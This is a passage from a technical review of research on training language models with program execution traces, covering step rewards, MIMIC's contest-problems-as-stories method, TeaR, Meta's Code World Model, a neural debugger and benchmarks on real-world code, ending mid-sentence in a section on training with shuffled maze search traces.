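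Trained models still get outputs right despite mistakes in the intermediate steps. On CRUXEval, the *StepCodeReasoner* model got 91.6 percent of outputs right but only 80.7 percent of printed values. Qin and colleagues measured the share of a program's blocks that a model completes before its first mistake. Training raised this share from 14.6 to 55.1 percent, and the trained model got 82.6 percent of outputs right. So at least 27 percent of all its answers must have been right despite a block that the researchers counted as wrong, though some of those blocks may have had only formatting errors. The paper's claim that its reward completely solves this problem is too strong.

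A language model could judge the steps without tying the reward to fixed checkpoints, but it would be less accurate than the interpreter. *The Imitation Game* uses a small judge model to score how far a response gets through a program's intermediate outputs. In a test by *StepCodeReasoner*, GPT-4o judged only 72.6 percent of execution states correctly, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B only 64.8 percent.

### Results on other tasks

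The best evidence that step rewards help with code writing comes from Tang and colleagues. They gave several models the same second round of reinforcement learning, in which the reward was the share of tests that the model's program passed. The table shows how the first round affected the results.

| First round | MBPP | LiveCodeBench, easy | LiveCodeBench, medium | BigCodeBench | Average of nine scores |
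|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 64.4 | 13.5 | 49.3 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuning, outcome reward | 86.1 | 69.5 | 14.4 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| Fine-tuning, step reward | 89.4 | 74.5 | 18.4 | 49.4 | 57.1 |

The step reward added 2.2 points to the average, mostly on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. In the fine-tuning experiments by Maimon and colleagues, practice with narrated traces had no such effect. The second round may explain the difference, since it let the model apply what it had learned about execution to writing programs. The other two studies found smaller gains, with *StepCodeReasoner* improving on its original model by 1.2 to 1.7 points on three code-writing benchmarks and CodeThinker's average rising by 0.13 points.

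The skill carries over to some unfamiliar code. On 241 programs that use outside libraries, the model trained with Tang and colleagues' step reward scored 64.7 percent and the one trained with their outcome reward scored 62.5, a difference of about five programs. CodeThinker was trained only on Python, but its average for output prediction in 17 languages rose from 41.3 to 44.4. Ruby improved by 20 points, and without it the average gain would be about 2 points.

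Only one of the three step-reward studies, by Qin and colleagues, reports results in mathematics. Their model's average on five benchmarks rose from 43.3 to 48.6 without any math training. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks. The score on MATH rose from 55.6 to 68.2, and the score on a set of 30 competition problems rose by 10 points, which means the model solved three more problems.

The MATH result is doubtful because the model gained less than 2 points on MATH500, which is 500 problems from the same benchmark. Before training, it scored about 12 points lower on the full benchmark than on those 500 problems, a far larger gap than chance would normally produce. It may have lost points on the full benchmark because of the form of its answers, and training may have corrected that. Qin and colleagues also didn't test an outcome-reward model on mathematics, so even a real improvement could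 have come from practice with programs, as in *Absolute Zero*, rather than from rewarding correct steps.

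## Contest programs rewritten as word problems

The step-reward methods of Tang, Qin and their colleagues show the model a program and train it to follow the program's execution. *The Imitation Game* describes MIMIC, a method that hides the program and turns the problem that the program solves into a short story. The model has to work out the answer in ordinary language. The hidden program still runs, and it supplies the correct answer and the intermediate states.

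Contest problems are easy to recognize from their variable names, input formats and size limits. The researchers want to stop models from recalling code when the question asks only for the answer to one small case.

### Does the wording trigger code?

To test this idea, the researchers gave a Qwen3 model contest problems in four versions: the original wording from the contest site Codeforces, the bare task, MIMIC's story, and a question written entirely by a model without constraints. The paper's text names the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but the table of results, which gives percentages, names the 8-billion one.

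| Version | Tried to write code | Correct | Correct, with code | Correct, without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest wording | 38.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| Bare task | 29.9 | 34.4 | 30.6 | 36.0 |
| Story | 0.7 | 42.2 | 15.0 | 42.4 |
| Freely written | 0.8 | 61.8 | 41.3 | 62.0 |

The story clearly stops the model from writing code, but that may not be the main reason accuracy rose. Accuracy also rose among answers without code, from 27.2 to 42.4 percent. If every answer to the contest wording had been as accurate as the ones without code, overall accuracy would have risen by only 3.4 points, compared with the actual rise of 18.4.

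Easier inputs could explain some of the rest. The researchers attribute the high score on the freely written version to easy inputs, but they don't say whether the other three versions shared the same inputs. Between the easiest and hardest problems, accuracy fell from 46.6 to 13.0 percent with the contest wording but only from 48.6 to 40.6 percent with the story. The researchers take this as a sign that recalling code does the most harm on hard problems. But their comparison of different inputs shows a similar pattern. Accuracy on the contests' official tests fell from 52.4 to 24.1 percent as problems got harder, while accuracy on the smallest generated inputs fell only from 51.8 to 48.4 percent. If the story version used more of those small inputs, its questions were easier regardless of the wording.

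### From program to story

MIMIC starts with 10,008 Codeforces problems, each with a solution that the site accepted. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, does all the writing. It first sorts the problems by the main skill they require. About 46 percent involve following rules or tracking a state, and 41 percent involve exact mathematics. The rest involve manipulating characters, processing data or reasoning about spatial layouts. The model also reduces each problem to its basic task. For `best_run`, the task would be to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list, or 0 if no stretch has a positive sum.

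Next, the model combines the task with a passage from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The instructions forbid variable names and any hint of the underlying formula. A second pass ties the background more closely to the question, which shortens the text by about 35 percent. With twenty stories for each problem, this stage produces about 200,000 questions. A story for `best_run` might read:

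> A river museum is preparing an exhibit on the flood of 1910. The harbor master recorded that the water rose 3 centimeters on Monday, fell 5 on Tuesday, rose 4 on Wednesday and rose 2 on Thursday. The curator wants to mark the unbroken run of days over which the river gained the most height. How many centimeters did the river gain over those days? If no run of days had a net gain, the answer is zero.

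In the third stage, the model adds new inputs. It reads the accepted program and looks for places where different inputs would change its behavior, such as branches and loop endings. It then writes five tiny inputs, five that each target one of these places, and ten random ones that follow set patterns. For `best_run`, it might choose [-2, -7, -1], for which the running total never rises above zero. Running the accepted program on each input gives the answer, and the model rewrites the story to fit the input, here as three days of falling water.

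In the last stage, the model adds print statements to the program, with a limit of 20 printed lines per run. For the river story, these might print each new value of `best` (3, 4 and 6). The model then receives the question, answer, program and printed states. It writes a numbered solution in the story's terms, without mentioning code.

The only check in this last stage compares the program's output with the known answer, before the model writes the solution. The researchers don't describe any check on the finished solution, or on whether the story still states the problem the program solves. If the river story lost its last sentence, the question about three days of falling water would no longer have a clear answer, but the example would still pass.

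The solutions also contain steps that are not in the trace. In one published example, a committee must arrange five manuscript codes to form the alphabetically earliest string. The trace gives the codes before and after sorting, but not the four pairwise comparisons that the solution uses to explain the order. The model had to work these out itself, and did so correctly. The solution also states the rule for comparing two codes without explaining how to arrive at it.

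### Training results

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with their long-reasoning mode switched off, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which always reasons before answering. The pipeline produced about 114,000 narrated solutions for fine-tuning. The researchers mixed these in equal parts with solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of math problems, because models fine-tuned on a single source tend to forget other skills. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with an outcome reward on about 10,000 questions that the untrained model answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts.

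The paper's average for general reasoning covers six tests, including one the researchers built with MIMIC from held-out problems. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score on that test from 41.2 to 52.2 percent, the model's largest gain on any of the six. Without that test, its average gain falls from 3.6 points to 2.1.

The general averages below exclude it and cover BBH, GPQA, DROP, the school science questions in ARC, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects. The math averages cover GSM8K and a harder variant of it, as well as MATH and 60 competition problems from AIME.

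| Training | 4B, general | 4B, math | 8B, general | 8B, math | DeepSeek, general | DeepSeek, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 64.2 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuning, math only | 63.7 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 68.1 | 53.8 | 57.8 |
| Fine-tuning, contest wording | 48.4 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, stories and math | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 69.1 | 53.3 | 63.0 |
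| Reinforcement learning, math only | 61.0 | 68.3 | 61.8 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 64.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, contest wording | 58.8 | 65.1 | 60.9 | 67.3 | 48.6 | 58.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, stories | 65.0 | 69.0 | 66.2 | 69.4 | 51.6 | 64.2 |

Fine-tuning on stories added little to what math solutions achieved alone. Compared with math-only fine-tuning, the general average was 1.5 points higher for Qwen3-4B, 0.9 higher for Qwen3-8B and 0.5 lower for DeepSeek.

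Reinforcement learning on stories raised the general averages by 2.1 to 2.5 points compared with no training. For the Qwen models, more than half of this gain came from DROP, whose numerical questions about passages resemble MIMIC's stories, so this is transfer to a fairly similar task.

More surprisingly, reinforcement learning on stories raised the math averages about as much as reinforcement learning on math problems, with a difference of at most 0.7 points for any model. As in *Absolute Zero*, models improved at mathematics without training on math problems. Two-thirds of Qwen3-4B's gain came from AIME, where its score rose from 15.6 to 28.3 percent. DeepSeek's score on MATH rose by almost 20 points, but some of that may come from learning to finish within the 4,096-token limit that the researchers set on answers in both training and testing.

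Fine-tuning on the contest wording lowered Qwen3-4B's scores by 14 points on the general tests and 21 in mathematics, compared with the model without fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that raw contest problems teach a model syntax at the expense of logic. However, they don't say whether this training data also included the math solutions that they had added to their own mix to prevent this kind of loss.

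The reinforcement-learning runs are easier to compare, and the contest wording did much less harm in them. It lowered the general averages by 0.8 to 3.7 points and slightly raised all three math averages. The stories still gave better results on both measures for every model, so the wording seems to matter.

The type of problem mattered too. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.6 on the paper's six general tests after reinforcement learning on only the problems about rules and states, and 63.8 after training on all five types. Training on character problems alone gave 61.9, compared with 60.2 without training.

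The researchers also tested precise tasks that programs handle easily. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B solved 40 of 100 small mazes, up from 22, and its score on string manipulation rose from 26.2 to 39.5 percent. On questions about counting and locating characters, it already scored 98.0 percent before training when it wrote out its reasoning, and training raised this to 99.2 percent. When it had to answer directly, it improved only from 38.6 to 41.3 percent.

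The trained model can reach a correct answer through unsound steps. In one published example, which the researchers present as a success, the task is to remove every leading 5 and f from a string that begins with "5ff84790". The model said it would keep everything from the third character onward, which would leave an f at the front, but it then gave the correct string without the f.

### The step reward

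The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with a step reward based on checkpoints in the program's run:

```
reward = k / K
```

K is the number of checkpoints and k is the number that the model completes correctly in its answer. If the river story had five checkpoints and an answer went wrong after the third, the answer would score 0.6.

In the main text, the researchers call this signal perfectly accurate and say it needs no outside neural network, which is true of the recorded states but not of the scoring. According to the appendix, a small judge model, Qwen3-4B, does the counting. The outcome reward is also inexact because it includes a check for whether one string contains another, so 16 might pass for 6.

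The table compares these rewards with two reward models that other researchers trained to judge the steps of math solutions. PRM800K is based on the human judgments used in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and Math-Shepherd is based on automatically generated labels.

| Reward for Qwen3-8B | General, six tests | General, without MIMIC's test | GPQA | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.2 | 64.0 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 44.6 |
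| Outcome reward | 63.8 | 66.2 | 42.6 | 69.4 | 48.0 |
| Step reward | 65.2 | 67.4 | 48.5 | 70.5 | 47.5 |
| PRM800K | 61.4 | 64.9 | 42.7 | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 62.1 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 46.0 |

The step reward raised the average across the six tests by 5.0 points, and the outcome reward alone raised it by 3.6. Excluding MIMIC's own test, the gains were 3.4 and 2.1 points.

Almost all of the step reward's remaining lead comes from GPQA. On the other four outside tests, the two rewards differ by less than 0.1 points on average. GPQA is a small test, and it is unclear why checkpoints from contest programs would help with graduate science in particular. Three-quarters of the 1.1-point lead in mathematics comes from AIME, where the model trained with the step reward solved two more problems. The outcome reward did slightly better on code. These results are encouraging for step rewards,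 but a second training run could easily produce different results.

The learned reward models did worse, but they scored each answer without access to the correct result, which both program-based rewards use. The comparison therefore shows that these models work poorly outside the mathematics they were trained on, but it doesn't test how well a learned reward model would do if it were also given the correct result.

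### Leaving out the program altogether

An earlier method, TeaR, also uses contest-style problems but gives the model no program to follow and no credit for intermediate states. *Teaching LLM to Reason* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a program's steps are often a poor guide to reasoning because programmers write code to handle large inputs. In the paper's example, a list of three numbers goes through three rounds of additions, and the task is to find the largest number at the end. The reference program builds a tree that stores the maximum of each part of the list. Reasoning through that program took 695 tokens, while updating the list directly took 236 and gave the same answer. A narrated trace of the program would teach the model the longer method, even though the trace would be accurate.

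Bao and colleagues made 200,000 examples from about 2,400 problems on the contest site LeetCode. They removed inputs and outputs longer than 200 characters, as well as problems whose answers are easy to guess, including any with eight or fewer possible answers. The model is given a problem and an input and can reason without restrictions. The researchers trained it with GRPO and an outcome reward.

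They also trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ordinary math problems, and on algorithmic problems that came with a reference program and instructions to follow its logic. The table gives average scores.

| Training | Math | Knowledge | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 56.5 | 40.6 | 37.7 |
| Math problems | 82.5 | 58.0 | 55.0 | 43.2 |
| Algorithmic problems with code | 82.4 | 57.9 | 54.6 | 42.3 |
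| TeaR | 83.1 | 59.1 | 55.5 | 46.7 |

Training on ordinary math problems produced nearly all of the gain in mathematics and code, probably in part through better instruction-following, as with TracePile, so most of the improvement is not specific to algorithmic problems. TeaR's clearest advantage is in logic, where it beat math training by 3.5 points. Adding the reference program lowered the logic average by 4.4 points and the other averages by about 1. At least in this experiment, models did better choosing their own steps than following the program's.

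TeaR also helped models that already reasoned at length. Across eleven benchmarks, it raised the average scores of distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters by 1.4, 3.1 and 2.0 points, respectively. The abstract reports the 7-billion-parameter model's gain as 5.9 percent, which is the relative increase. Bao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train that model to write programs for the same problems, which raised its average on the logic benchmarks by 1.7 points, compared with 5.6 for TeaR.

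### Why MIMIC's comparison with rival methods fails

*The Imitation Game* reports that MIMIC did far better than both TeaR and CoE (the narrated program runs that Chen and colleagues used in TracePile). The published scores cannot support that ranking. For each of these two methods, the paper lists 13 benchmark scores for Qwen3-4B and 13 for DeepSeek. All 52 are identical to the scores of the models that the researchers trained on raw Codeforces problems. Separate training runs would not match this closely.

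The paper doesn't explain the match. The researchers may have used their own runs as stand-ins, since reinforcement learning on raw contest problems is close to TeaR's training method, or someone may have copied the wrong rows. Either way, the scores are not evidence about models trained on the rivals' published data. The CoE row shows Qwen3-4B losing 21 points in mathematics, whereas Chen and colleagues found gains for all four models they trained.

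MIMIC's scores for Jung and colleagues' narrated traces also conflict with the original results, though they are not copies. Training on these traces lowers Qwen3-4B's BBH score from 76.0 to 66.9 in MIMIC's comparison, while Jung and colleagues found a gain of almost six points. The 4,096-token limit may partly explain the difference, because Jung and colleagues' trained model often wrote longer answers than that.

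## Large models trained to simulate Python, and where they fail

Most researchers have added traces late in training, by fine-tuning models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In September 2025, Meta released the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces much earlier in the process and on a far larger scale. A world model predicts how an environment responds to an action. Here the environment is the Python interpreter, and each action is a line of code.

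### Meta's Code World Model

According to *CWM*, Meta first trained the model on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. Meta then trained it on another 5 trillion tokens in mid-training, a large stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that uses a different mix of data. Data made for the project was 30 percent of this mix. That data included both traces and recordings of coding agents at work, so traces alone were less than 30 percent.

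| Data | Amount |
|---|---|
| Traces of Python functions | More than 120 million functions |
| Traces of contest solutions | 70,000 traces of 33,000 programs |
| Traces of repository tests | About 70,000 versions of real projects |
| Narrated traces | 75 million from functions, 110,000 from contest solutions |
| Agent sessions | 3 million attempts to fix bugs or add missing code |

The contest programs are the most complex standalone code in this collection, and the limits on trace length removed most of them. Meta started with about 262,000 solutions and kept one in eight.

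In a slightly simplified version of the model's trace format, with words in place of its special markers, the `best_run` example begins and ends like this:

```
call    {xs: [3, -5, 4, 2]}                   def best_run(xs):
line    {xs: ..}                              run = 0
line    {xs: .., run: 0}                      best = 0
line    {xs: .., run: .., best: 0}            for x in xs:
line    {xs: .., run: .., best: .., x: 3}     run = max(0, run + x)
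line    {xs: .., run: 3, best: .., x: ..}     best = max(best, run)
line    {xs: .., run: .., best: 3, x: ..}     for x in xs:
line    {xs: .., run: .., best: .., x: -5}    run = max(0, run + x)
line    {xs: .., run: 0, best: .., x: ..}     best = max(best, run)
        (rows for the rest of the loop)
line    {xs: .., run: .., best: .., x: ..}    return best
return                                        return best    6
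```

Each row shows the variables before its line runs, and two dots stand for a value that has not changed. The model writes both the values and the code on the right, so it also has to work out which line runs next.

After mid-training, Meta fine-tuned the model and trained it with reinforcement learning on programming contests, math problems and bugs in real projects. The next table compares the resulting model with Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model of the same size. The last four rows show results for both models with long reasoning mode off.

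| Benchmark | Code World Model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, writing | 68.6 | 65.7 |
| MATH500 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 81.4 |
| CRUXEval, output | 83.4 | 72.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| MBPP | 73.4 | 78.2 |
| GPQA | 40.6 | 49.5 |

The Code World Model has a large lead only in output prediction, the skill most similar to predicting the execution traces it was trained on. But the two models differ in nearly all their training data, so this comparison can't show what caused the lead.

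The model's score of 94.3 percent on CRUXEval with long reasoning depended partly on reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the model got 83.3 percent of outputs right when it reasoned in ordinary language and 87.3 percent when it wrote a full trace. Reinforcement learning raised the ordinary-language score by 11 points and the trace score by less than half a point. None of the reinforcement-learning exercises involved predicting a program's output, so practice at solving other problems apparently made the model better at reasoning about code. Traces were still shorter, averaging 497 tokens, compared with 1,164 for ordinary-language reasoning.

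### What the traces contributed

A smaller experiment in *CWM* isolates the effect of the traces. Meta trained several 8-billion-parameter models on the same 6 trillion tokens, then trained each on a different mix of data for 1 trillion more. SWE-bench Verified, in the last column, is a set of 500 real issues from public software projects. For each issue, the model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Pull requests are changes that programmers have proposed to a project.

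| Added to the mix | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Adding traces raised the output prediction score by 29 points and the input prediction score by about 6. The SWE-bench score fell by 0.2 points, or one issue, while adding agent sessions raised it by 3.7 points. The full-size model resolved 53.9 percent of these issues in a single attempt, but this experiment provides no evidence that the traces contributed to that result.

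The pattern closely resembles what Maimon and colleagues found when they added narrated traces during fine-tuning. In their matched test, which also covered mathematics, narrated traces lowered GSM8K scores by 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for the smaller one, but raised MATH500 scores by 1.0 and 0.8 points, respectively. These changes are too small and inconsistent to suggest better mathematical reasoning.

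Meta's researchers hope that a model that already knows how code behaves will learn more from reinforcement learning, but their experiment didn't test this because the small models were only fine-tuned. Tang and colleagues found some support for the idea in their work on step rewards, where practice with program states improved a later round of training in code writing. Meta released versions of the large model from after mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can see what the last two stages changed. But there is no 32-billion-parameter version trained without traces, so they can't measure the effect of the traces.

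### Models that simulate their own code

Maimon and colleagues tried to use better simulation of code to help models write better programs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models and the base version of the Code World Model on narrated traces and other reasoning data. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, including about 143,000 output-prediction exercises with an outcome reward.

The narrations contained errors. In one published sample, a function much like `best_run` processes the list [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The narration describes a running value as growing by 1 at each step, although it stays at 1. The final answer is right, so the example passed the check.

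Most of the Code World Model's skill at predicting the outputs of contest programs came from reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model predicted 30 and 38 percent of outputs correctly on two sets of these programs, and about 89 percent on both after reinforcement learning on output prediction. Meta's released version got only 60 and 69 percent, although it scored 94.3 percent on CRUXEval.

Narrated traces still helped after reinforcement learning, raising the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on the two sets by 4.0 and 5.5 points and the 3-billion-parameter model's by 9.3 and 13.5. These gains are much smaller than the roughly 30 points that narrated traces added on CRUXEval after fine-tuning alone, although the tests differ. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models some of what they would otherwise have learned from traces.

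The researchers then trained the Code World Model to correct its own programs in a loop:

1. The model writes a program for a contest problem.
2. In a separate prompt, without the expected answers, it predicts what the program will print for each public test.
3. A third prompt shows the predicted and expected outputs, and the model either submits the program or rewrites it.

Suppose the model wrote `best_run` with `min` instead of `max` in line 6. For [3, -5, 4, 2], it should predict that the program outputs 0. The expected output is 6, so the third prompt would reveal a mistake. During training, the real interpreter supplied the outputs. The model relied on its own predictions only at test time, when it could write up to ten programs.

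| Version of the Code World Model | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 49.0 | 57.4 |
| Trained further on contest problems only | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Revising with predicted outputs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Revising with real outputs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

The model in the second row is the fair control because it also had further training on contests. Revising with predicted outputs solved about seven more of the 282 CodeContests problems than the control did, and four more of the 287 from LiveCodeBench. Using real outputs instead roughly doubled those gains. The control wrote only one program per problem, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

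On CodeContests, the revising model's first programs were right 57.8 percent of the time, three points below the control. Learning two tasks at once may have made it slightly worse at writing programs. Its revisions fixed 10.4 percent of all programs and broke 5.0 percent, raising its score to 63.2 percent. Choosing among ten separate programs by their predicted passes was simpler and did better.

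The loop does not work without training. It lowered the released model's scores by 4.8 and 7.4 points and Qwen3-32B's by 10.6 and 20.1. The researchers read the attempts and found that the models predicted outputs badly and did not use the feedback.

### Jumping through a program like a debugger

Both methods can spend many tokens on parts of a run that don't matter. A programmer using a debugger usually skips those parts, for example by setting a breakpoint, a line where the program pauses. Beck and colleagues trained models to skip them too, without running the program. Their "neural debugger" accepts commands to enter a function call, step over it, go to the current function's return, or go to a chosen line.

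For `best_run`, a breakpoint at line 7 would take the model from the first line straight to this state:

```
line 7   return best   xs=[3, -5, 4, 2]  run=6  best=6  x=2
```

The model must produce both sixes without writing the rows in between. To make training data, the researchers turned Meta's traces into debugging sessions with randomly chosen commands. They fine-tuned the Code World Model on 50 billion tokens of these sessions and trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model from scratch.

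The large model predicted the next state exactly right more than 90 percent of the time for each of the four main commands. With the same amount of debugger training, the small model was about 5 percentage points behind on single steps and more than 15 behind on jumps. Training it on three times as much data narrowed both gaps considerably.

On CRUXEval, the large model scored 83.2 percent when the prompt named the return line to jump to, and 77.9 percent when the prompt told it only to go to the function's return. The released Code World Model scored 87.7 percent when it wrote the whole trace, but 58.1 percent when it had to jump to the return in its own format. Debugger training therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost by skipping the steps.

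Beck and colleagues did not test whether this helps anyone find or fix a bug. They also chose the debugging commands at random, so the training sessions don't show how a programmer would search for a mistake.

### Where the simulation breaks

Rahmani found that the released Code World Model was very prone to errors with strings. Its traces could also get too long, because it writes a new row for every line it executes. With a limit of about 8,192 tokens, only 0.8 percent of CRUXEval traces ran out of space. On 723 runs of HumanEval programs, 4.1 percent did, accounting for almost half of all failures there.

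Some failures occur because a single line hides several operations, as line 5 of `best_run` hides the intermediate value -2. Rahmani rewrote programs that the model had got wrong so that such values would appear:

```
total = run + x
run = max(0, total)
```

He also replaced some text operations with explicit loops. These changes raised the CRUXEval score from 85.0 to 90.4 percent. That figure is somewhat generous because he changed only programs the model had already failed, so the rewrites could only raise the score. The rewritten programs are also longer and produce longer traces, which worsens the length problem.

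Rahmani studied long runs using programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables, with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = b, a, d, e, c`. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 rearrangements. In most failures, it wrote the wrong next line of code and then executed that line correctly, which made all the later states wrong.

When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still got 90 percent of final states right after 128 rearrangements. If errors were independent, that would mean about 99.9 percent accuracy per step. The model could evidently update the variables but repeatedly failed to track which line to execute next.

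This seems to conflict with the experiments by Armengol-Estapé and by Beck and their colleagues, in which models predicted the next line more reliably than the values of variables. The difference is probably due to the kind of program, since Rahmani's programs consist of many nearly identical lines, and a model can copy the wrong one more easily than in ordinary programs, where lines look different from one another. A conventional program could supply the next line in such cases, but when the code has branches and loops, the next line depends on the values the model has predicted.

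### Tests on real-world code

CRUXEval's short functions are much simpler than most working software. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) builds a harder test from existing benchmarks and popular Python projects. It measures each function in nine ways, including how deeply its loops and conditions are nested, how many outside libraries it calls, and how many complex objects it uses. It then sorts the functions into a simpler and a more complex group. Every function it kept from CRUXEval and HumanEval fell into the simpler group.

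The next table shows the percentage of correct predictions on 500 of these problems, half from each group. All the models date from 2025, so the scores don't represent current models.

| Model | Output, simpler | Output, complex | Input, simpler | Input, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.4 | 44.4 | 72.4 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.2 | 41.2 | 70.0 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.6 | 38.4 | 70.0 | 30.4 |
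| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.6 | 37.2 | 69.6 | 30.8 |
| Code World Model | 69.6 | 34.0 | 59.2 | 23.6 |

Every model lost at least 34 points on predicting outputs when the code became more complex. The Code World Model scored lowest in all four columns, even though Meta had trained it on traces of tests from thousands of real projects. That training may still have helped, but there is no version trained without traces to compare it with.

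Strict scoring, which required every part of the returned object to be right, explains little of the drop in output prediction. Giving credit for the correct parts raised the average on complex functions only from 36.1 to 40.2 percent. For input prediction, partial credit raised the average from 28.2 to 60.8 percent, so the models often recovered most of an input but missed some details.

*Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (Bogomolov and Zharov, 2026) evaluated more recent models on a different task. Each model received a software test and up to 500,000 characters of the library the test used, and had to predict whether the test would pass. The 435 examples came from SWE-bench Verified, with tests run before and after programmers fixed a bug. The table gives the share of failing tests that each model identified, and the share of its predicted failures that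 were real.

| Model | Failing tests identified (%) | Predicted failures that were real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5 | 98.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.0 | 90.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.5 | 95.9 |
| Code World Model | 21.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.5 | 83.3 |

GPT-5.5 did far better than the rest, identifying three times as many failing tests as GPT-5.4. The Code World Model was well behind the leaders, but it identified more failures than either Qwen3 model, including one with seven times as many parameters. Its training on traces may have helped, though its training on bug fixing could have too.

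That advantage did not extend to other properties of a run. The Code World Model was worse than Qwen3-30B at predicting how much memory and time a test would use. In 247 cases, it predicted a running time of zero, with the explanation that it could not calculate the exact figure. This gap is understandable because its traces record lines and variables, not time or memory. No model was good at finding the most resource-intensive parts of a program, and even the best included the right function or line in its top five guesses less than 20 percent of the time.

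Most of the models predicted that too many tests would pass. Bogomolov and Zharov suggest that models rely on the names and comments in code instead of following what it does. In the faulty `best_run`, for instance, the names still suggest that it finds the best run. Bogomolov and Zharov cite *CodeCrash* (2025), a study of how misleading text in code affects models' reasoning, but they did not change any names or comments to test their suggestion. They also asked the models for an explanation of only two to four sentences, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had little room to trace the test.

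The newer model GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on contest-style programs, though it too lost accuracy on longer runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* warns against treating such a drop as proof of any particular failure inside the model.

### Simulating a program or running it

For contest programs, running the code is better than simulating it. Running it usually takes seconds at most, and Maimon and colleagues got better results with real outputs in both of the ways they used them. Their model also struggled to simulate difficult calculations, such as multiplying large numbers, which an interpreter does exactly.

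Even the Code World Model's best SWE-bench score depended on running code. The model resolved 53.9 percent of issues in one attempt. Choosing the most common of many proposed fixes raised the score to 58.4 percent. Choosing among 16 fixes by running tests on them, including tests the model wrote, raised it to 65.8 percent.

Running a program can't always settle whether it will ever stop, because one that is still going after an hour might finish a minute later or never. For *CWM*, Meta tested whether models could answer this question for 230 small programs, half of which run forever on some input. The Code World Model was right 94 percent of the time when it reasoned at length, but so was Qwen3-32B. Meta's trace training was evidently not necessary for this skill.

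Simulation is more attractive when a run is slow or expensive. Maimon and colleagues give the example of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning tasks on which a run can take up to nine hours. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the output of such runs. The code alone doesn't determine the result, so the model also receives information about the data, the available software and the time limit. Its developers kept failed runs in the training data because a model trained only on successful ones is least accurate on faulty programs, which an automated search most needs to rule out.

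A prediction can be useful in such a search without being perfect. The developer can use predictions to decide which experiments to run first, and running those experiments will expose any wrong predictions about them. But if a wrong prediction rules out a good experiment, the developer may never run it and discover the mistake.

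## Experiments that train on wrong or unrelated steps

If execution traces help because their steps are right, models trained on wrong steps should do worse. None of the studies so far tests this directly. Jung and colleagues came closest, but their two sets of training examples also differed in how many final answers were correct. Other researchers, working mostly outside code, have deliberately corrupted the steps, with results ranging from no harm to a near-total loss of ability. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model needs the steps to reach the answer.

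### Swapped traces in mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models used the architecture of Qwen2.5 0.5B with a smaller vocabulary, which reduced their size to about 380 million parameters. Each training example contained a maze, the record of a search through it, and a correct path.

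The records came from A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest value of g + h. Here g is the number of moves from the start, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace has two kinds of entry:

```
create 5 7 c4 c9    add cell (5, 7) to the list: g is 4, h is 9
close  5 7 c4 c9    take cell (5, 7) off the list and explore from it
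```

A program can replay such a trace and find the first illegal step, such as an attempt to enter a wall. A trace is valid only if every step is legal and the search produces the path the model gives.

The researchers made the wrong training data by shuffling the search traces among the 500,000 training problems. Each maze kept its correct path but came with the trace from an unrelated maze.

They trained models on two kinds of maze and tested them on five. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops and differ in their corridors and dead ends. Caves have open chambers and loops, and random-wall grids have 30 to 50 percent of their cells blocked. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a legal path and, in parentheses, the percentage of those answers that had a valid trace. Each column after the first shows one model, labeled by its training mazes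 and traces.

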